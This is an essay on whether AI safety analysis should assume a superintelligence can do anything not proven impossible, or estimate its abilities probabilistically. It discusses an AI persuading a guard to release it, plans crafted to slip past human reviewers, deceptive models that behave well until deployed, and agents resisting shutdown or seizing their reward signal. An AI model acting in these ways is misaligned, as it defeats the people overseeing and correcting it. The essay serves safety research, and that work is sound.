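# Worst-Case and Probabilistic Assumptions About What a Superintelligence Could Do

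## The two stances and the terms they use

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. Nobody has built one yet, so anyone analysing its safety has to make assumptions about what it could do. Some people make the worst-case assumption that it would have every ability nobody has shown to be impossible. Others make probabilistic estimates, in which they assign a probability, or a range of probabilities, to each specific ability and act on that figure. The choice affects how engineers design a system and how much they are willing to give up for the sake of caution.

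### Could an AI talk its way out?

Suppose a company keeps a superintelligence on an isolated computer. The system's only contact with the world is by text with one guard, who can release it. Could it talk the guard into letting it out?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this question into a game in 2002. Under his published rules, one person plays the AI, another plays the gatekeeper, and they chat in private for at least two hours. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper freely chooses to release the AI. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none. Neither player may reveal what they said. Yudkowsky played the AI and won the first two games, against people who had said they could not imagine any argument that would persuade them. His essay *Shut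 up and do the impossible!* (2008) describes three more games, played for higher stakes. He won one and lost two.

Nobody has shown that the guard could resist every possible text, so someone who assumes the worst treats the system as able to persuade the guard and holds that safety must not depend on the guard's firmness. Yudkowsky argues in the 2008 essay that a person's failure to think of a convincing argument does not show that none exists. Adding a second guard helps little, because whatever can persuade one person may well persuade two. On this view, the better remedy is a system that would not look for a way out.

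An estimator wants to know how likely a particular system is to get a particular guard to open the door in a given amount of time. The games provide little evidence for such an estimate, and Yudkowsky calls their results "strictly anecdotal evidence". For someone who starts with no opinion about the success rate, three wins in five games leave a 95 percent range of roughly 22 to 88 percent. That range also applies only to one human player against a handful of volunteers.

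Much better data now exist on a related ability, persuasion through text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. AI models shifted opinions on British policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, and they were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. When the researchers restricted the AI to human typing speed and message length in one condition, its advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared. An estimator would raise the figure for persuasion and might also adopt a simple precaution, limiting the speed and length of the AI's messages.

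How far these results apply to the guard is mostly a guess. The participants were online volunteers with no duty to refuse, and the models were not superintelligent. The effect on opinions also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a median of ten months, but that is little reassurance here because a guard only has to give in once.

### What counts as a superintelligence

How persuasive an AI the guard would face depends on how one defines superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives an unusually concrete definition. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish at least about ten times faster. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because with good enough tools they could build a superintelligence to solve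 the problem, and then no machine could count as better than the humans. A superintelligence must also be broadly capable, so AlphaFold, which is superhuman only at predicting protein structures, does not qualify.

Genewein and colleagues also state that such a system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligence. They do not assume that a superintelligence could cure ageing or rearrange matter at will with nanobots.

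The definition therefore sets a minimum for the system's abilities but no maximum. If ten thousand psychologists, negotiators and con artists could work out over ten years how to persuade this guard, a superintelligence could almost certainly do it too. If they could not, the definition does not tell us whether a superintelligence could. Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to reduce this uncertainty. Researchers can extrapolate from today's systems, at the risk that a superintelligence looks nothing like the trend. They can also reason down from "universal AI", a mathematical ideal of an agent that performs as well as possible on average across all computable tasks, which no computer can run. Estimators mostly start from today's systems, while people who assume the worst start near the theoretical limit and rule out only what they can show to be out of reach.

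### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Both stances are about capability, meaning what a system could do if it tried. Propensity is how likely the system is to use an ability harmfully. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions and propensities as what it tends to do in real deployment. Safeguards are the protective measures around the system. In the guard's case, capability is whether the system could find the right words, propensity is how likely it would be to look for them, and a second lock on the door would be a safeguard.

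The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions for losing control of an AI: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. Harm generally requires all three. Similarly, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU's Code of Practice makes AI providers examine a model's propensities and its affordances (the openings it has to act on the world) as well as its capabilities.

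There is decent evidence that capability is a poor predictor of propensity in current models. *VirtualCrime* (2026) put language models into simulated crimes and scored what they did. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally competent, completing 85.2 and 84.2 percent of their turns without failure, but their rates of excess harm were 18.3 and 5.0 percent, respectively. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared a larger set of models and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety. It is unclear whether this holds for far more capable systems.

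Safeguards are harder to separate from capability, because rating a safeguard requires assuming something about the system it is meant to contain. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) splits the risk into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, but evading a monitor is also a capability. A rule that the guard must consult a colleague is a strong safeguard against a weak persuader but may be worthless against a superintelligence.

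### The security mindset

The worst-case stance borrows heavily from computer security. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. He recalls a toy ant farm that came with a card to post to the manufacturer, who would then mail live ants. Schneier noticed that the company would send ants to any address written on the card. He also describes a driver who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name.

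Several of Schneier's readers objected to the contrast, replying that good engineers think about failure all the time. One reader, Pat Cahalan, answered that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose. In *Security is Mathematics*, Colin Percival disputed Schneier's view that the habit is very hard to teach, and said universities had been teaching it for centuries.

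Yudkowsky took up the idea in 2017 in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue for MIRI between a security professional named Coral and a philanthropist named Amber. Coral first notes that a one-kilobyte input can take about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different values. If 10¹⁰⁰ of those make a program misbehave, random inputs would hit one about once in 10²³⁰⁰ tries, which is effectively never, even at a billion tries a second. An intelligent attacker who understands the program may still find one by searching for it deliberately.

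Coral then splits the security mindset in two. The easier half is "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks, judging how likely they are, and blocking them. The harder half is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. Her example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid hides the file in a protected part of the disk, encrypts it, and hides the key somewhere else. Amber's version could use seven keys in seven places and gain very little, because an attacker who can read two hidden parts of the disk can probably read all of them. All these defences rely on the assumption that nobody can get at the disk.

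The deeper solution is to stop storing passwords. The computer keeps only a one-way hash of each, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but infeasible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares it with the stored hash. A thief who reads the whole file still cannot log in with the hashes, so the designer no longer needs to estimate how likely a theft is, at least for this purpose.

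Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. He had once discussed measuring how fast an AI was improving itself, so that it would not get too far ahead overnight while nobody was watching. The other person thought such rapid gains unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that the code should be harmless however fast the AI improves, so that nobody has to guess. This is the most defensible version of the worst-case assumption. It asks designers to make an AI safe whether or not it can improve in a millisecond or hypnotise a guard, so nobody has to believe that it can. Yudkowsky's omnipotence test is the extreme form of this demand.

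The password example also shows how hard it is to avoid every assumption about what attackers can do. A hash protects the file only if attackers cannot reverse it, which is itself an assumption about their abilities. Coral concedes this when she keeps the file hidden as a second line of defence, in case the hash "is secretly broken". Her design is still an improvement, because it replaces a shaky assumption about ability with a much firmer one.

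### The probabilistic tradition

Reactor and aircraft engineers have long worked with probabilities instead. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke reactor accidents down into chains of component failures, estimated how often each failure would occur and combined the results. Aircraft makers must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) brought this style of analysis to AI. It treats escape from containment as an uncertain event that depends on decisions about confinement and enforcement, and it lists persuading the gatekeepers among the routes. These probabilities are harder to estimate than those for pumps and valves, because there are no records of superintelligence failures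 and because a superintelligence might deliberately choose the worst moment to fail.

### Who has to prove what

The two stances differ most clearly when evidence is missing. Under the worst-case assumption, anyone who wants to rely on a superintelligence being unable to do something must prove that it can't, and until then it is assumed to be able to. A probabilistic estimate assumes neither answer, so people need to give reasons whether they put the guard's chance of giving in at 5 percent or 95 percent.

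In an example from Yudkowsky's dialogue, somebody finds an input that crashes an operating system. Both sides have the same evidence, but they disagree about who has to produce more. The ordinary paranoid does not rate the bug as extremely critical until someone shows that an attacker could use it to steal data. The OpenBSD project, which builds a secure operating system, treats any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole, on the reasoning that a crash proves the developers wrong about how their own code behaves.

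Either rule can go badly wrong. Almost nobody can prove that a mind far better than ours could not do some particular thing, so a strict worst-case analyst may end up forbidding the system to send the guard any text at all, which leaves little reason to run it. An analyst who estimates probabilities may produce a number that does not mean much. Yudkowsky said that any figure for his own chances of solving problems that look impossible would be "a wildly unstable probability estimate", and a developer who wants to release a product has a strong incentive to pick whichever end of an unstable range makes the product look safer.

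Assumptions about what a superintelligence could do appear in two kinds of document. A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, with which abilities and by which route. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the threat model includes an AI that can persuade anyone, the safety case cannot rely on a well-trained human guard.

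In practice the two stances are ends of a range, and an analyst's place on it depends largely on what they accept as "shown impossible". An analyst who accepts only a mathematical proof is at one end, but one who accepts very strong evidence is already judging probability, with a strict cut-off. Many people also use both stances for different jobs. A security team might set an AI's access rights as though it could exploit any flaw in the software, then use estimates to decide which flaws to fix first. Nuclear regulators require plants to withstand a fixed list of accidents and also commission probabilistic studies. Coral emphasises assumptions, but she also wants defences against users who choose "password" as their password, because so many do. Schneier published an attack on worst-case thinking two years after his essay on the security mindset.

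## When it makes sense to assume the worst

People can assume the worst about an AI for unrelated reasons. One person may believe that a clever opponent is looking for the system's weak points, while another may think disaster is unlikely but work on preventing it because extra work would do the most good there. In 2021 Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, listed six reasons for worst-case thinking and argued that people often mix them up, as he had just noticed himself doing.

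Mary Phuong, another AI safety researcher, suggested separating reasons for assuming the worst that support a prediction that things will go badly from those that support a decision to focus on the cases where they would. If somebody objects that a scenario is far-fetched, a person who predicted it has to dispute the objection, but a person who is choosing what to work on can agree and keep working on the scenario.

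### When something is searching for the failure

If an AI has goals its developers did not intend, and ten smart people check its proposed actions for hidden traps, Shlegeris expects the AI to propose a harmful action that all ten miss. Such actions are rare, but as with the rare inputs in Coral's example, that is little comfort. This is adversarial selection, in which a search picks out the rare harmful option because it is harmful or because it serves the searcher's goal.

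Let p be the share of possible plans that are harmful and would get past the reviewers. If an AI searches N independent plans for one of these, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, a search over ten million plans succeeds with probability above 0.9999. If p is one in a trillion, the same search succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts.

| Harmful plans that slip past review | Search over ten thousand plans | Search over ten million | Search over a trillion |
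|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.001% | 1% | almost 100% |
| One in a trillion | 0.000001% | 0.001% | 63% |

Shlegeris says that blocking some but not all of the ways an unaligned AI could succeed achieves very little. This is true as long as the AI can search enough plans to be likely to find one that still works. If one plan in a million would work and the AI can search ten million, reviewers who block 90 percent of the workable plans only lower its chance of success to 63 percent. If they block 99.9 percent, the chance falls to about 1 percent, and from there halving the remaining workable plans roughly halves the risk.

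So a great deal depends on N. Under the worst-case assumption, the search is unlimited and the AI finds any gap that exists. Anyone who assumes less has to estimate the AI's capability, specifically how large a search it can carry out.

It is also hard to make, because counting the plans an AI considers would not settle it. An AI that understands its reviewers can go straight to the promising plans, so ten thousand well-chosen plans may be as useful to it as billions of random ones. But it has to predict which plans will pass. If it can only find out by submitting them, the reviewers will probably catch many bad plans before one succeeds, and they will know that the AI is trying to get bad plans past them.

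Some critics think it is wrong to start from an unlimited search. One compared it to opposing bigger bombs because a big enough bomb would collapse into a black hole, which is true but irrelevant to any bomb that people will build. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a milder version of this argument. It accepts that alien motives in an AI are a real concern, but argues that they are less worrying at intermediate levels of ability, since developers do not need motives that would stay safe under extremely hard optimisation. This seems right for intermediate systems, but it is much less reassuring about a superintelligence, whose search could be enormous.

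A search can also produce strange results without any hostile intent. Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) gives two small examples. In the first, a single draw from a standard bell curve exceeds 4 less than once in 10,000 tries, but the largest of a million draws almost certainly does. In the second, a search draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, that number may be near either end, and changing 0.499 to 0.501 makes very little difference. With a vast number of draws, it is almost certainly close to 1, but the same change makes it almost certainly close to 0. A small error in what one asks for can therefore determine the result of a strong search even if it would be harmless in a weak one.

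Anyone who rejects this reason for assuming the worst has to show that nothing favours the harmful option, that no harmful option exists, or that harmful options are too rare for this particular searcher to find. Otherwise, the right reply to "that is far-fetched" is that a random plan would be unlikely to do something so bizarre, but the search process is picking out bizarre plans.

It is fair to ask someone for a working attack if they say a specific flaw exists, but not if they only doubt a developer's claim to be 99.99999 percent sure that there are no critical flaws.

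### When most of the options are bad

Things can also go badly when nobody is searching for a failure, if most of the possible outcomes are bad. Some researchers argue that training is such a case. They think there are more ways for a model to end up deceptive, behaving well only until its developers deploy it, than to end up reliably sharing its developers' goals, so training will probably produce a deceptive model.

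Shlegeris's central distinction is between a misaligned AI and the process of training an AI. A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, may look for a way through its safeguards. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors and does not look for a way through anything. If half the models it might find are aligned, the developers have a 50 percent chance of getting an aligned one. If 1 percent are dangerous and a new technique removes nine-tenths of those, the risk drops to about 0.1 percent. The same improvement made little difference against the AI searching ten million plans. The risk from training depends on how common dangerous models are, whereas the risk from a powerful enough searcher may depend only on whether a gap in the safeguards exists.

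Evidence about what training tends to produce would remove this reason for assuming the worst. Counting the conceivable bad models is not enough, because training has inductive biases that make some solutions far more likely than others that fit the data equally well.

Good test scores don't rule out the worst case either. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) points out that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. It calls for a statistical theory of how the structure of the data shapes the structure of the model. Until such a theory exists, a person who is told that a worst-case scenario is far-fetched should reply that it may be quite likely, and then argue about the actual probability distribution.

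### Is training an adversary?

In 2023 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of AI doom at about 5 percent, used this distinction to argue against Yudkowsky that the security mindset is a poor guide to giving an AI good values. A defence that blocks 99 percent of new computer attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Pope argued that a training technique that produces good values 99 percent of the time will keep doing so, because the biases of gradient descent do not shift to defeat it.

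Pope accepted that users write inputs designed to make deployed chatbots misbehave, and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. But an AI that does not exist yet cannot interfere with the training meant to prevent it. Pope also thought that perfect resistance to hostile inputs was the wrong standard, since enough pain or exhaustion could make any human act badly. People and AIs should instead be judged by whether they steer away from situations that would make them act badly.

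If developers train a hundred models independently, each with a 99 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. That risk comes from repetition alone, without anyone searching for failures, and cutting the failure rate tenfold would reduce it to about 10 percent.

One reader replied that the important question is whether the system is "thinking back", and that anyone with an alignment proposal should ask what happens if the AI thinks about the proposal. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would think back, but said that the laws governing training do not. The reader accepted this, but thought developers still need the security mindset before training starts, when they decide what to train for. Training searches for a program that scores well on a chosen objective and dataset, and the reader thought most such choices would produce a misaligned AI.

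Pope was more optimistic about those choices because large models that have learned from a lot of text tend to generalise sensibly from a few further examples, whereas earlier models found shortcuts that fitted the examples without learning the intended task. Another reader objected that even a language model would have a reason to get round its restrictions if they blocked a lasting goal it was pursuing.

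A training process can favour a harmful option without being an adversary. If a company rewards a coding model for how well its software seems to work in the first hour after launch, the training favours good code, but also code that hides complaints or tampers with the logs. If the company discovers the tampering a month later and trains against it, the new model may have learned not to tamper at all, or only to avoid tampering that people would discover within a month.

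The danger depends partly on what a system is trained to optimise. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses "helpers", AI systems that help train or check a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a flaw in a helper if the helper supplies its training signal, or if the main system has become aware of its own situation. It is less likely to exploit a helper whose output has little to do with what the main system is being optimised for, such as a tool that inspects the main system's internal workings. The risk also depends on how much computing power is available for developing an exploit.

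Pope is right that training is not an adversary, and a developer who treats it as one will overestimate some risks. But as the replies point out, the choice of objective can still be unsafe. The useful test is whether the harmful behaviour would score better than the intended behaviour. If it would, a strong enough search will tend to find the harmful behaviour even without an adversary.

### When you want a solution that works everywhere

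Cryptographers often assume the worst without believing it. The inventors of public-key encryption asked whether two people could communicate privately even if an eavesdropper read every message between them. They didn't need to believe that such an eavesdropper existed. A method that works against someone who reads every message also works against someone who reads only some of them, but the reverse is not always true.

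Goldreich (2019) argues in *On the Foundations of Cryptography* that attackers act after the designer has finished, and will try things the designer did not foresee. He therefore sees little sense in assuming anything about an attacker's strategy, and thinks designers can only justify assumptions about the attacker's computing ability.

As with the hashed passwords, this still requires an assumption about the attacker's ability, and here the mathematics depends on it. Goldreich counts an attack's chance of success, μ, as negligible if 1 − (1 − μ)^N stays below 0.01 for every feasible number of attempts N. This is the same formula as for the AI's search through its plans, but with a cap on N. Usually, N can grow as any fixed power of the security parameter (roughly, the length of the key) but no faster. Without a cap, according to Jorge Villar's lecture notes on cryptology, only a few positive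 results remain, such as perfect one-time encryption, which needs a secret key as long as the message.

In practice, the cap is an estimate of the resources available to attackers. The US standards agency NIST defined its lowest security category for new encryption schemes as being at least as hard to break as searching for a 128-bit key. *Update on category 1 security* estimated that such an attack on ordinary computers would take roughly six to ten orders of magnitude more resources than a nation state might manage.

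A designer who assumes that the attacker has a quantum computer still has to work out what that attacker can do against each cryptographic scheme. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda cites a 2026 estimate that a fast enough quantum computer could break 256-bit elliptic curves, a common form of public-key encryption, in minutes. Breaking the standard AES-128 cipher would take about 4 × 10²³ times the computing resources.

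Some AI researchers have similarly developed training techniques on the assumption that they will have no tools for reading a model's internal workings. They expect to have such tools but don't want the techniques to depend on them. The omnipotence test extends this kind of worst-case assumption to everything an AI might be able to do.

This reason fails if the pessimistic assumption makes the problem provably impossible, as it often does in machine learning. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems, so a learner that assumes nothing about its data has no guaranteed performance on new cases. A solution that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, but the option with the least bad worst case (the maximin choice) may not be acceptable.

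One way to make a worst-case problem easier is to assume the worst about a single feature and make ordinary statistical assumptions about the rest. Another is to require less of the system, such as doing almost as well as the best fixed strategy would have done. If someone objects that the scenario is far-fetched, a researcher can agree that it probably is, but reply that a solution would work however things turn out and that they have seen no proof that one is impossible.

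### Working where effort counts most

A person can also focus on bad scenarios because work on them goes further. Suppose the chance of a good outcome, p, follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises with the amount of safety progress and falls with the difficulty of the problem:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(progress − difficulty))

The slope of this curve, p(1 − p), measures how much a little more progress helps. It is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50 percent but only 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, at 1 percent or 99 percent, so extra work makes little difference when success is nearly impossible or nearly certain.

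Suppose a researcher thinks the problem is probably easy. She gives an 80 percent chance to a world where success is 99 percent likely, and a 20 percent chance to a harder world where success is 50 percent likely. Her overall estimate of disaster is only about 11 percent. Yet extra progress does about six times as much expected good in the harder world (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05) as in the easy one (0.8 × 0.0099 = 0.008), so she should probably work on the harder world even though she thinks it unlikely. Shlegeris says this is a large part of why many researchers with fairly low estimates of doom study scenarios that would surprise them.

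The same calculation leads a pessimist to the opposite conclusion. If he gives an 80 percent chance to a world where success is 1 percent likely and a 20 percent chance to one where it is 50 percent likely, his work matters most in the better world, even though he thinks that world is less likely.

Yudkowsky makes the pessimist's case in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), another dialogue between Coral and Amber. Amber has invested in a company whose trading drones will carry money, and its head, Mr. Topaz, has no interest in security. She asks Coral to advise him, since even a 10 percent chance of a secure product would be valuable. Coral answers that the odds against success are perhaps 1,000,000 to 1, and that good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which would raise the chance of success from about 0.0001 percent to 0.0005 percent. The same fivefold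 improvement in the odds would raise a 15 percent chance of success to about 47 percent.

Amber then proposes to assume that Coral is wrong, because she can win only if Coral is wrong. This resembles the pessimist's strategy, except that the pessimist chooses which scenario to work on, while Amber adopts a belief about which scenario she is in. Coral could just about accept someone doing this once in a lifetime, but the probabilities of repeated assumptions multiply. A plan that relies on five independent assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of fitting the real world.

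This reason fails if the researcher is wrong about where the slope is. The logistic curve is a convenient model that nobody has measured. It also leaves out how many people are already working on each case. If everyone is preparing for the 50 percent world, one more person may do more good in the 90 percent world. Problems in easier worlds may be quicker to solve, and many ideas and skills are useful in easy and hard worlds alike. A researcher whose scenario is called far-fetched should agree, and explain why working on it would still help more than working on the likelier case.

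### Many small failures and optimistic plans

A system may need many things to go right. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join the team labelling an AI's training data and poison it, but he suspects there are a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If a hundred independent failures each have a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. If each has a 0.01 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 percent.

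This problem is common in ordinary software. A mortgage startup relied on twelve outside services that each worked at least 95 percent of the time, but its app was often down. If each service worked exactly 95 percent of the time and failed independently of the others, all twelve would be working at once only 54 percent of the time.

*Security Mindset*, an essay on lessons from more than twenty years of software failures, describes a routine for finding such problems. The author asked development teams to think of at least three ways somebody could misuse each feature. For example, a customer might order 2⁶⁴ + 1 items, or try to pay minus $100 and get a refund.

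This reason is weaker when backups keep any single failure from being fatal, when the total risk is small, or when people can easily repair the failures. Even Coral accepts that a company can wait for bugs to appear if its product handles no money or valuable data, cannot hurt anyone and has no internet connection. A former fraud-prevention consultant replied to that dialogue that banks lose a tolerable amount to fraud every year and may be right not to buy all the protection that security experts recommend. Another reader was less sure, because a small security hole can unexpectedly grow. If somebody calls one of these failures far-fetched, it probably won't happen, but it is one of many possible failures and is worth fixing if the fix is easy.

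The planning fallacy is a weaker reason to assume the worst. People tend to expect their own projects to go better than similar projects have gone. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested this reason to Shlegeris. It justifies moving an estimate towards the record of similar projects, which may be far from the worst case. The argument fails if the planner has a good forecasting record, or if there is evidence that they have already corrected for the bias. The person raising it should answer "that is far-fetched" by showing how often similar plans worked and what the planners had expected.

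### Checking the reason

Before adopting a worst-case assumption, it helps to ask:

- Who or what is selecting the harmful option, and how large a search can it carry out? An argument that names no searcher, or treats gradient descent as a conspirator, is using the wrong reason.
- If nothing is searching, how common are the bad outcomes among those likely to occur? A long list of conceivable bad models is a warning sign when it comes with no evidence about which ones training produces.
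- Is the assumption there to make a solution more general? If so, it is not a forecast. A researcher who assumed an all-seeing eavesdropper to test a method cannot later cite the eavesdropper as a reason to expect disaster.
- Would work on this scenario help more than work on a likelier one? Be suspicious when a scenario becomes more probable in somebody's telling after they have spent a year on it.
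- Do the small failures add up to a serious risk, and what would it cost to prevent them? People misapply this reason when they never estimate the total.
- Has somebody already corrected for optimism? Adding a margin for the planning fallacy, a second for unknown failures and then taking the worst case counts the same worry three times.

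## Designing an AI to be safe whatever it can do

Most safety plans contain a guess about what the AI cannot do. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, from a wiki where Yudkowsky published many of his ideas about alignment, offers a way to find those guesses. Developers consider whether the AI's code would lead to disaster if the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If so, they have written a program that only ignorance or weakness keeps from hurting people.

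An AI passes the test if it stays aligned, avoids catastrophe or fails safely, even if it couldn't use unlimited power well. Yudkowsky accepts that perhaps no design could use such power well, but thinks a program ought to be able to detect that something very strange has happened, save itself to disk and stop. A program that would do something destructive instead has a bug, even if its developers are sure it will never be omnipotent.

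Yudkowsky's analogy is a NASA rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would not relax even if the next such alignment were a century away. Correct code would not blow up the rocket under any alignment, so there must be a general mistake in the code. Yudkowsky argues that guesses about what an AI can't learn or do likewise should not be "load-bearing premises" of its safety.

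Failures that look harmless sometimes turn out to matter. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* recounts how companies sent emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming replies would vanish. Somebody registered the domain and received bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

The analogy is weaker for omnipotence. Rocket code has a correct behaviour under every alignment of the planets, but there may be no correct behaviour for an omnipotent agent except stopping. Most decent people would probably fail the test, and employers don't reject them for that reason. Still, if imagining omnipotence shows that an AI has the wrong goal, it has that goal in ordinary cases too.

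### Avoiding a contest with the AI

A broader rule underlies the test. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, developers should design an AI so that it and its operators never come into conflict. If the AI has an off switch, they should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch. If they don't want the AI on the internet, they should build one that would not go online even if it had a connection.

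As with the guard, developers can never be confident that an AI looking for a way out will fail. Even if it does fail, they have spent computing power on a search for ways to defeat them.

Yudkowsky gives two examples of designs that pass the test. In the first, the AI detects any new capability and pauses until a programmer approves its use, so nobody has to notice a sudden gain and press a pause button in time. In the second, developers list the kinds of plan they allow, rather than the features of bad plans, and generalise cautiously from that list. If the AI suddenly has many strange new options, it takes none of them until its users approve more kinds of plan.

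Both designs remove one guess about capability but still require measuring it. To pause at a new capability, the AI must recognise it before using it. The list of approved plans must also describe each plan in enough detail. Given approval for a plan that sounds harmless, such as "Send the guard a text message", a superintelligence might find a text that gets the guard to open the door.

Yudkowsky also uses estimates of what a realistic AI could do, but only to choose backup precautions. After designing an AI that doesn't want unapproved contact with the outside world, developers might still put it in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, and check that there are no phone masts nearby. A nuclear plant's containment shell is a similar backup, since nobody intends the core to melt. In *Niceness is the first line of defense* (2017), Yudkowsky advises designing the AI first as though such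 barriers did not exist, so that they don't distract developers from building an AI that has no wish to break them.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, challenged the test in the discussion below the entry. He asked whether an AI with many subsystems, or a world with many AIs, must stay safe even if one of them becomes omniscient and the rest don't. Christiano thought this would be nice to have but ambitious, and perhaps unimportant. He did not expect huge gaps in power to open up without the AI systems that were designing new ones noticing. Whether to prepare for such gaps therefore depends on how likely they are.

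Christiano also anticipated the objection that, if a large enough gap would break the system, we shouldn't trust the real gap to be small enough. He did not find this compelling where designers can say fairly precisely how large a gap they can tolerate.

Yudkowsky answered that the test does cover subsystems. He said that if an AI becomes unsafe when part A gets much smarter than part B, it should detect this and limit A, shut down or otherwise fail safely. He asked Christiano what mechanism would keep the AI safe in that case. Another reader pointed out that Christiano had said the case was unlikely, not that the AI would be safe in it.

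The two positions are closer than they sound, because Yudkowsky's detector needs a threshold for "too far ahead", which is the tolerable gap that Christiano wants designers to state. Christiano would rely on evidence that the gap will stay below that threshold, whereas Yudkowsky wants the machine to check. A check that is easy to run is worth having either way, but it won't help if A can fool it or pull ahead between measurements.

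Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* gives the example of an AI in which one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the suggester becomes too much more capable than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. One researcher commented that his own scheme needed only the mild assumption that one more training update does not make a model much better. Another replied that a model trained on both sides of an unequal game might improve faster at one side than the other. The first agreed that these were the interesting cases, and that designers can rarely rely on so weak an assumption.

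### Does anyone know how to pass?

Nobody has shown how to build a highly capable AI that passes the test, and Arbital calls putting the non-adversarial principle into practice "a major open problem". For example, an AI with the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. If designers give it the added goal of having an off switch, it still has a reason to keep people from pressing the switch. If they give it the goal of having the switch pressed whenever people wish to press it, it has a reason to keep people from wishing to. If they make it willing to shut down, it may first build a helper to finish fetching the coffee. They could try to keep it from thinking about the switch, but a good model of the world will include the switch.

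*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) may come closest to a solution. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives the agent five separate goals, in order of priority: defer to the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible side effects, and do the task. In the simplest version, the agent can disable the switch and act, wait for the human's decision, or shut itself down.

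Suppose the five goals have weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. An agent that disables the switch instead of waiting loses 14 points for deference, because its score on that goal falls from +1 to −1. It could gain at most 13 points elsewhere: 8 for honesty, 3 for avoiding side effects and 2 for the task. None of these numbers depends on the agent's ability, so it waits however clever it is, which is the kind of guarantee the omnipotence test requires.

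But a real AI has to learn what counts as deference or a side effect. Nayebi proves a limit on the chance of failure when the learned scores are slightly wrong, provided that they are close to the true scores in every possible history. With the weights above, keeping that limit at 1 percent would require the total score to be accurate to about 0.001 points in every history, even if the agent plans perfectly. Nobody knows how to confirm such accuracy for a large neural network, and a powerful search may settle on the histories where the error is greatest. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of data coverage and generalisation, which seems optimistic for a superintelligence.

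So if passing the test were a condition for release, no highly capable AI could currently be released. The test is more useful for finding mistakes in a design. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal AI, maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would train the agent by controlling the signal. His student Nick Hay noticed that a powerful enough AIXI would get more reward by seizing the signal for itself. He could see that the design was wrong without estimating when an AI might be able to do this.

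Garrabrant accepts that people may have to depend on systems that become unsafe as they grow more capable, and take care not to make them too capable. He asks only that they realise they are doing so. This seems the right way to use a failed test, but somebody then has to estimate how capable the systems can become before they are unsafe.

### The halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no checker can inspect every possible AI and correctly report whether it will cause harm. Developers therefore cannot rely on such a checker instead of designing an AI to be safe. The proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

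The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful if T finishes.
3. The new program causes harm if and only if T finishes, so the checker's verdict reveals whether T finishes.
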